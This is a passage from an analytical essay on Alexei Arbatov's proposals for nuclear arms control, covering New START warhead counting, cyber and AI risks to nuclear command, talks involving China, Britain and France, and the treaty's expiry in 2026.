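Arbatov did not show his calculation, but the following one gives the same result. Suppose a country has 60 bombers, a figure chosen here for illustration. New START counts them as 60 warheads, which leaves 1,490 of the permitted 1,550 for missiles. Arbatov put the number of weapons actually loaded at about 2,000, so the bombers must carry the other 510, or eight or nine each. If all 510 counted towards the ceiling, 1,040 warheads would be left for missiles, a cut of 450, or 30 per cent.

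The size of the cut depends heavily on the bomber loads. In *A New Era of Arms Control*, Arbatov gave a real total of 2,100 to 2,200, which would make the cut 37 to 44 per cent. A government could also take weapons off its bombers and keep more of its missiles.

Air forces would object that they need long-range conventional missiles for ordinary wars. Arbatov replied that the wars in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Syria had used hundreds of such missiles at most. Only a war between great powers would require thousands, and he wanted the treaty to discourage preparations for such a war. His examples predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a long war in which Russia has relied heavily on these missiles against a large country. His argument also leaves out China. American planners want long-range conventional missiles partly for a possible war in the Pacific, and a treaty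 with Moscow would restrict those missiles but not China's.

His design has a bigger political problem, because it leaves out missile defence and tactical nuclear weapons, which he thought negotiators could not tackle immediately. The loss of the ABM Treaty was Moscow's main objection to further talks after 2010. According to Karaganov and Suslov, there was near-consensus in Washington that the next treaty must include Russia's tactical weapons. Arbatov had picked the weapons that inspectors could count most easily, and each government would have had to sign without getting what it most wanted.

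### Why a cyber attack might hamper a first strike

Most writers on cyber weapons worry that an attacker could use them to prevent retaliation. Arbatov pointed out that they might also disrupt a first strike, because a first strike requires much better coordination and precision than retaliation does.

A country trying to destroy several hundred missile silos has to assign warheads to every silo and make them arrive at nearly the same time. If an intruder in its command network delays some launches or corrupts some orders, part of the other side's force survives and may fire back. Retaliation requires much less coordination, because a country that has already been attacked can do unacceptable damage with whatever missiles remain, even if they leave late and out of order.

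The advantage shifts to the attacker if the target is the early-warning system. An attacker that disabled or deceived the satellites that detect launches could hit missiles in their silos before the other government knew of the attack. Russia would have more to fear from this than the United States because it depends more on launch on warning.

Arbatov left open which effect would matter more. The attacker probably has the advantage, because it chooses when to act. To disrupt a first strike, the victim would need access to the attacker's network before the strike began, which carries the risk of escalation that Zhao and Li described. But an attacker cannot rehearse a cyber attack on an enemy's nuclear command system under realistic conditions. Arbatov doubted that anyone could rely on such a weapon when failure might lead to nuclear retaliation.

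He therefore proposed that Russia and the United States make a political promise not to attack each other's strategic command and information systems. He compared it with their promise not to aim nuclear missiles at each other. Neither promise can be verified, but he thought the earlier one had helped. Although the new promise would not stop a government that had decided on war, it might make commanders a little less quick to blame the other superpower when a system fails. The two countries could then investigate together whether a terrorist or a third country was responsible.

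### Drones with artificial intelligence

Each of these works has at most a few sentences on artificial intelligence. In *Arms and Diplomacy*, Arbatov wrote that its effect on strategic stability is as hard to predict as that of cyber weapons. But he argued that whether a treaty can cover an autonomous weapon depends on political will and on the type of carrier, where it is based, the longest range it has reached in tests and the kind of warhead, not on how the weapon is controlled. Poseidon is his main example. He thought aerial drones would be extremely hard to ban but were not yet important in the strategic balance.

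The rule makes sense for Poseidon. The torpedo is large, and a cap on the number deployed would limit the damage these weapons could do, however advanced their software. Earlier treaties worked similarly. Negotiators never found a way to limit missile accuracy, but they reduced its effect by limiting the missiles themselves.

The rule does not help when the danger lies in the software. Two drones could be identical except that one needs a person to approve its target and the other selects its own. An inspector would count them the same way because they have the same carrier and range. A software update could turn one into the other overnight, and a satellite could not photograph the change. Small drones would also fall below any sensible range limit, although they can damage strategic bombers if launched close to an airfield. Ukraine launched such an attack from trucks in June 2025.

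The revisionists had a point on this subject. Karaganov and Suslov wanted the nuclear powers to work out rules for military uses of artificial intelligence, or at least to learn about one another's approaches. Such rules would be hard to verify, but they would address how a weapon behaves. Arbatov had accepted an unverifiable promise about cyber attacks, so he had no principled reason to refuse one about autonomous weapons, but he did not propose any.

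### A wider definition of stability

Karaganov and Suslov thought the 1990 definition of strategic stability was out of date. They wanted it to mean that nuclear powers can prevent any military clash with each other, since any clash could grow into nuclear war. They objected that under the traditional definition, a conventional war between Russia and the United States would count as a failure of stability only if someone used nuclear weapons, and that nothing could guarantee that no one would.

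Arbatov kept the old definition of stability but widened it. In 1990 negotiators had worried about a massive strike meant to disarm the other side. By 2019 a government might also be tempted to use a few nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war, or to respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Arbatov therefore proposed defining stability as a relationship with "no incentives for any use of nuclear weapons". Taken literally, this goes too far, because deterrence depends on each side having a reason to retaliate. His 2020 wording is better because it refers to first use, whether massive or limited.

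If fear of conventional defeat is a reason to use nuclear weapons, negotiators have to deal with conventional armies as well. Arbatov wanted Russia and NATO to reduce their conventional forces and keep them further apart, as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had done. That treaty had also opened the way to large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, but it was no longer in force.

The 1990 definition was narrow, so it was easy to turn into rules about warheads and launchers. Arbatov's version describes the danger better but is harder to write into a treaty. It is still more practical than the alternative, because no treaty can require governments to stay out of every clash.

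### Why the other nuclear powers could not simply join

The revisionists' second argument was that a world with nine nuclear powers could not rely on treaties between two. Arbatov replied that the two superpowers had owned 98 per cent of about 45,700 nuclear weapons at the start of the 1990s and still owned 92 per cent of 14,500 in 2019. Each had three to four times as many as the other seven countries combined, so he argued that neither needed to wait for those countries before making further cuts.

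These figures show that Russia and the United States could safely have gone on negotiating without China, but not that Washington would want to. Karaganov and Suslov expected American leaders of either party to resist cuts with Russia that let China narrow the gap. Some of the experts they consulted thought China could have 500 to 600 strategic warheads within five years and more than 1,000 by the end of the following decade, though most doubted that its leaders would choose to build that many. Arbatov conceded that China could multiply its arsenal and that nobody outside the country knew its plans.

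He did not think good intentions would bring the other countries in. From fifty years of negotiations he derived four conditions for an agreement:

- **Mutual deterrence.** Each country must gain security from the other's cuts, so their forces have to threaten each other.
- **Rough parity.** No government will sign a treaty that makes its opponent's superiority legal. Arbatov agreed with Suslov that deterrence does not require equal numbers, but thought bargaining does.
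- **Comparable weapons.** The countries must limit the same types, or trade one type for another.
- **Verification.** Neither side will take the other's word.

Most pairs of nuclear powers fail the first condition. India worries about China and Pakistan, and has no reason to make concessions in return for cuts in British or French forces. Israel is concerned about Pakistan's weapons and Iran's nuclear programme. Only Russia and the United States met all four conditions. Arbatov thought that the United States and China, India and Pakistan, and India and China might also meet them in theory, though he had reservations about parity.

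Washington most wanted to include China, and Arbatov tried to work out what it could be offered. China had about 100 nuclear missiles of the types the INF Treaty had banned, and perhaps 2,000 conventional ones. A common ceiling of 2,000 would freeze China's force while allowing Russia and the United States to build up to the same level. A low ceiling would make China scrap most of its missiles for little in return. Beijing would probably demand that sea-launched cruise missiles count too. Arbatov put the American total at over 6,000, although the breakdown in his notes adds up to about 5,700.

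Equality in strategic weapons would require the superpowers to cut their forces to a seventh or an eighth of their size, or China to expand its own sevenfold or eightfold. Arbatov found it hard to say which would frighten Washington more.

As a compromise, Arbatov proposed putting the United States, Russia and China under one ceiling, at the level of New START. It would cover intercontinental missiles, bombers and their cruise missiles, gliders, and every land-based missile with a range above 500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. Each country could choose its own mixture. China could build more intercontinental missiles if it gave up the regional missiles that worried the United States. The United States and Russia could deploy medium-range missiles again if they cut strategic ones. A separate limit of 500 to 600 strategic missiles and bombers would prevent a rapid Chinese build-up.

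The trade is ingenious, but how much China would have to give up depends on the ceiling. Counting its roughly 140 strategic weapons and its regional missiles, China would start with up to 2,240 weapons. It would have to scrap about 700 under a ceiling of 1,550, the official New START figure, but almost none under a ceiling of 2,200, the upper end of Arbatov's estimate of what the treaty really allowed. He did not choose between the two. Even the separate limit would let China roughly quadruple its strategic missiles and bombers. Arbatov called the scheme a step backward from the INF Treaty.

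Russia also had reasons to hesitate. Karaganov and Suslov argued that strict inspections are suited to relations between adversaries and would damage Moscow's partnership with Beijing. Suslov added that Russia would lose its status as Washington's only partner in managing nuclear stability. By 2020 Arbatov did not expect an early deal. He wrote that the two superpowers would have to concede considerably more than China, and that neither was ready to do so. He thought they would have to resume their own negotiations before any other country could join.

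## 2022 to 2026: war, AI in nuclear command and the end of New START

The talks Arbatov wanted the two superpowers to resume began in Geneva in the summer of 2021. American negotiators proposed cuts in all nuclear weapons, including tactical ones. The Russians wanted to limit every strategic weapon, whether nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. Washington broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later Moscow suspended New START. It cited the Western aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on Russia, and the fact that the treaty did not count British and French nuclear forces.

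Arbatov gave his fullest account of these events in *Disarmament in History and at Present* (2024), an article for the Russian journal *Polis*. He stays close to the official line on the war, listing NATO's expansion among its causes and describing Western arms deliveries as indirect participation in the fighting. Russians have risked prison for criticizing the war in public since March 2022, so it is hard to tell how much of this he believes. He still contradicts influential people in Moscow on nuclear weapons.

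### Why few people feared a strategic strike

Arbatov argues that earlier treaties made the war in Ukraine less dangerous. Talk of nuclear escalation over Ukraine has been about tactical weapons and limited strikes, whereas people feared massive strikes during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and again in 1983, when American missiles were arriving in Europe. He credits the INF Treaty and the strategic treaties up to New START, which left neither side able to gain from striking first. In *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, an interview with Anufriev (2024), he said that nobody worried about strategic weapons even in an "almost direct confrontation". Under START I, 350 intercontinental missiles and 84 heavy bombers had also left Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

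The comparison with 1983 supports Arbatov's argument. The ABM Treaty was in force that year, but much of the fear came from the Pershing-2, which no treaty covered. It is harder to explain why the calm lasted after the INF Treaty ended and Moscow suspended New START. Arbatov answers that the two arsenals kept the structure the treaties had given them. If so, the protection will weaken as either side changes its forces. Some of that protection may also have little to do with treaties, since both countries built missile submarines for their own reasons.

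In *Nuclear Metamorphoses*, an essay he also wrote during the war, Arbatov nevertheless called nuclear war more likely than ever before. The two statements are compatible if the war he fears would begin with a few tactical weapons and escalate.

The fighting reached some strategic forces. Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Review 2025*, a yearbook that Arbatov edited, describe the Ukrainian drone attack of 1 June 2025 on Russia's long-range aviation. Small drones flew out of converted truck containers near four air bases, and an attack on a fifth base apparently failed. Russian officials admitted that aircraft had caught fire but said all of them could be repaired.

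This was close to the scenario that Arbatov and his co-authors had described in 2017, in which a conventional raid destroys nuclear bombers and Moscow takes it for the start of a counterforce strike. Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up such a raid with, and most of Russia's ability to retaliate lies in its missiles. The episode shows that the loss of some bombers is not enough to cause a nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence of how Moscow would respond to a US attack on the same bases.

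### Against a preventive nuclear strike

By 2024, Sergei Karaganov, who had argued in 2019 that numerical limits were obsolete, was calling for the preventive use of nuclear weapons. Arbatov wrote in the *Polis* article that, for the first time in Russian history, prominent figures were openly advocating such use to ensure success in Ukraine. He added that the idea so far had no support in official doctrine or in the statements of Russia's leaders.

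In a second 2024 article, on nuclear deterrence and disarmament in a polycentric world, Arbatov grouped Karaganov with John Bolton, a former US national security adviser who had written that Putin did the world a favour by suspending New START. Arbatov thought that Russians and Americans who wanted to end arms control were strengthening each other, and that none of them clearly explained what should replace it.

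Arbatov objects to a limited strike mainly because he thinks nobody could keep it limited. He expects that once a country crosses the nuclear threshold, massive exchanges would follow quickly, without a step-by-step escalation. He also rejects the idea that arsenals have shrunk enough to make nuclear war survivable. By his estimate, 10 to 15 per cent of about 1,500 strategic warheads, or 150 to 225, would do unacceptable damage to either country. Some officers say that one should strike first if a fight is inevitable, and he replies that striking first may itself make the fight inevitable.

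Arbatov is too certain about how a limited nuclear war would end, because no nuclear powers have ever fought one. But his case against a preventive strike does not depend on that certainty. Anyone who recommends such a strike has to be confident that the other side will back down, and serious doubt about that is enough reason to reject the advice.

### Separate deals for Britain, France and China

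In 2020 Arbatov had suggested putting the United States, Russia and China under the same ceiling, but by 2024 he had given up on a single deal for several powers. Britain's defence secretary had proposed in 2008 that the five recognized nuclear powers hold talks, but their many meetings had not limited a single weapon. The three smaller powers wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals towards the smaller powers' level first, while the superpowers wanted guarantees that the other three would not build up.

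Arbatov thought that equal numbers for all five countries would suit neither superpower. Russia would have a third as many weapons as the three NATO countries together, and the United States half as many as Russia and China together. He thought counting British and French weapons in the American total would not work either, because by his figures it would give Russia a legal lead over the United States of 14 per cent in deployed missiles and bombers and 30 per cent in warheads.

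A joint limit for Russia and China would be even worse for Moscow. If they shared New START's 1,550 warheads and China built 1,500, as the Pentagon had predicted for 2035, Russia would be left with 50. Arbatov also saw no concessions for Russia and China to exchange while they remained partners and did not aim to deter each other.

He therefore proposed separate agreements between adversaries. Russia would accept a ceiling on one component of its strategic forces, and Britain and France combined would accept an equal ceiling. The United States and China could do the same for the long-range weapons that worried them most. SALT I was a precedent because it limited only parts of each arsenal. A partial agreement would ease some fears without writing Russia's overall superiority over Britain and France into law.

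Arbatov did not name the component, although the choice matters. Britain and France together were expected to have about 550 warheads, including spares, by the middle of the decade. A ceiling near their current level would require cuts only from Russia, while one near Russia's level would let them expand. He had the same difficulty fitting China's medium-range missiles under a common limit. Britain and France would also ask why they should sign while the rest of Russia's arsenal could still reach them. Arbatov conceded that detailed proposals were premature as long as the smaller powers refused to take part.

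### Decision time and artificial intelligence

The *Polis* article opens with the possibility that governments might give supercomputers control over the use of weapons. It then says little about artificial intelligence until a short passage near the end, where Arbatov lists it with cyber warfare, space weapons and quantum computers and leaves them all to "a separate study". That passage nevertheless contains his most important argument about AI:

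1. The effect of AI on the risk of accidental war depends on how much time leaders have to decide on a nuclear response.
2. Their time depends on how early they learn of an attack, and on whether their forces and command systems would survive it.
3. Warning and survival depend on the strategic balance, which treaties can shape.

If a computer reports an incoming attack, a president whose missiles are mostly on submarines at sea can wait to see whether anything explodes, while one who relies on silos may have to launch before the warheads land. In the glider attack on Minot that Fetter and his co-authors calculated, the president would have at most two minutes after radar confirmation. That is too short for anyone to check how the computer produced its warning, so the government would be tempted to leave more of the work to software. Arbatov makes a similar point about "Star Wars", whose weapons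 would have had to act so fast that their command systems would have needed full automation.

A treaty that moved warheads from silos to submarines would make a computer error less dangerous, even if the negotiators never mentioned computers. Arbatov writes that without such concepts, the only possible reaction to a new technology is "Help!"

The argument is difficult to apply to Russia because outsiders do not know how long its leaders would wait. Anufriev asked Arbatov about the view of Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, that Soviet plans required some enemy warheads to land before the Soviet Union fired. If the same is true today, a false alarm alone could not start a war. Arbatov read the policy differently. He thought the first warheads might land before Russia had launched all its missiles, simply because northern bases are closer to the attacker. His figures for Russia's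 silos do not settle the matter either. He has estimated that they hold about half of the country's warheads, but he told Anufriev that up to 70 per cent were on submarines or mobile missiles.

AI can also change the strategic balance in a way that a treaty counting warheads would not reflect. In a chapter of *Strategic Review 2025*, Natalia Romashkina and Dmitry Stefanovich, two of Arbatov's colleagues at IMEMO, argue that AI's most dangerous strategic use may be to find nuclear weapons in real time, with data from very large groups of satellites. An attacker would still need weapons that could reach the targets quickly. But if mobile missiles became easy to find, Russia might have to launch them on warning too. When Arbatov offered reassurance about mobile missiles in 2020, he assumed only three or four satellites.

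Romashkina and Stefanovich also see benefits. AI could plan safer patrol routes for missiles and submarines, and make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Both changes would give leaders more time. The two writers conclude that nobody can yet say whether AI's overall effect will be good or bad.

More time would not solve every problem, though. The same chapter describes the Gospel, a system the Israeli army has used to select targets in Gaza. It reportedly produces roughly 100 to 500 targets a day, and an officer reviews them before a strike. Romashkina and Stefanovich report doubts that people can properly check so many. Even without an incoming missile to respond to, the officers have to decide how far to trust a recommendation whose basis they may be unable to examine.

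A nuclear false alarm could present the same difficulty. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false because it showed only a few missiles and radars had detected nothing. Had a single AI system merged the satellite and radar data into one assessment, Petrov would have had no separate evidence to check it against, even with ten more minutes to decide.

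Mistakes can also build up slowly. In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence agencies spent years looking for signs that NATO was preparing a first strike, and Moscow then mistook the NATO exercise Able Archer for real attack preparations. Software that sifts intelligence reports could mislead a government in the same way over several months. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, questions the more basic assumption that the threat of mutual destruction will keep leaders cautious once AI is involved in nuclear decisions. Arbatov's argument explains why haste is dangerous, but these risks call for rules about how people use AI systems.

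Arbatov does not say which tasks a nuclear power should keep from software, or how another country could check. Romashkina and Stefanovich are more specific, naming tasks in Russia's missile forces that include missile warning, communications, target planning and logistics. They quote the forces' commander as saying that replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently inappropriate", which does not rule it out later. They want governments to compare their practices and agree on common terms, and they mention other experts' proposals to keep AI out of certain weapons and improve emergency communications.

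The yearbook's unsigned introduction states that AI technologies "cannot be controlled using traditional arms control methods". This is striking because Arbatov, who edited the book, has spent most of his career defending those methods. The statement does not quite contradict his 2020 claim that treaties could limit the vehicles that carry autonomous weapons, but it is a concession that traditional methods cannot control software in a command centre.

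The *Polis* article also recounts how a Soviet clause in the 1972 ABM Treaty backfired. Soviet negotiators had asked for the clause, which covered future defences based on "other physical principles", to protect a laser project in Kazakhstan. The laser failed, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration cited the clause to argue that it could develop and test space-based defences. Arbatov does not draw this lesson, but a vague promise about AI could backfire in the same way if it were written to protect one country's project.

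Russian officials have sounded more confident. On 25 June 2024 Arbatov spoke with Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, at the Primakov Readings, a Moscow conference that TASS covered in *Senior Russian diplomat calls for preventing 'nuclear chaos'*. Antonov reported for Reuters that Ryabkov said Russia's work on nuclear deterrence would keep it secure for decades, even as countries competed in AI. Arbatov suggested that a multipolar world could slide into nuclear chaos unless Moscow and Washington talked. Ryabkov then used the phrase himself, and headlines credited him with it.

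### The end of New START

Arbatov told Anufriev that Russia should keep New START but postpone negotiations on a new treaty until after the war, because it would be strange to carry on calmly in the middle of such a conflict. Yet his own examples support negotiating during a war. He recalled that Moscow received Richard Nixon in 1972 and signed two arms agreements while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam and hitting Soviet ships there. He also said that armed conflicts become "doubly dangerous" without arms control, which implies that the war made talks more urgent.

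By 2025 Arbatov sounded more pessimistic. On 29 June that year the website NG-Dipcourier published an interview with him headlined "Farewell, Nuclear Disarmament?", according to a notice from IMEMO. In *Nuclear Disarmament as a Vanishing Scenery* (2025), published in August, he called the system of nuclear treaties humanity's greatest historic achievement and said that it was falling apart. In 2019 he had mostly blamed politicians who had inherited arms control without effort, and had thought that better leaders could repair it. In 2025 he blamed tension between the great powers, a changing world order and new weapons, which give less reason for that hope.

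In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year after it expired. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea. *Strategic Review 2025*, which went to print in January 2026, pointed out that the one extension the treaty allowed had already been used and that there was no time to negotiate another agreement. It concluded that parallel political promises were the best outcome to hope for.

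New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, the newspaper Kommersant (2026) wrote that Washington had declined Moscow's offer and wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

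Without the limits, the United States could expand its deployed forces much faster than it can build missiles, because, as Arbatov had explained to Anufriev, it could load more warheads onto the missiles and bombers it already has. Trident submarine missiles carry four or five warheads but have room for eight to twelve. Two hundred Minuteman land missiles could carry three each instead of one, which adds 400. Bombers could carry twice their usual load or more. This would raise the American total from about 1,700 warheads to 3,500, and the navy could load its share within months. Arbatov saw little military point in the increase, because the United States still could not disarm Russia. In the *Polis* article he cited an estimate that abandoning all limits would add at least $440 billion to the cost of American strategic forces.

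Arbatov was wrong in 2019 to think a follow-on treaty possible within five years, but he correctly predicted that losing the INF Treaty would bring back missiles with short flight times. Russia fired its new medium-range Oreshnik, with a conventional payload, at a Ukrainian factory in November 2024. In August 2025 it dropped its moratorium on deploying such missiles and then prepared to station the Oreshnik in Belarus. *Strategic Review 2025* blames American preparations in Germany and the Philippines.

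Arbatov had been cautious about China, saying in 2020 that nobody outside the country knew its plans. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads and would have about 1,000 by 2030, though it no longer predicted 1,500 by 2035. Even 1,500 would be less than half of either the American or the Russian total stockpile, so his argument that the two countries could safely go first in arms control still holds numerically. It failed to persuade Washington, which made China's participation one of its conditions for an agreement.

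Arbatov's treaty design left American missile defence for later, but that has also become harder to do. In 2025 Trump announced the Golden Dome, a system meant to protect the whole United States, with interceptors in orbit and AI helping to coordinate them. *Strategic Review 2025* predicts that costs and technical problems will shrink it, as they shrank "Star Wars", but that it will influence Russian and Chinese weapons programmes for years. Arbatov had long argued that no defence could stop a full Russian strike, and nothing built so far contradicts him, but Moscow may still refuse to limit its missiles while the plan exists.

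In November 2026 Putin, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. The five recognized nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.
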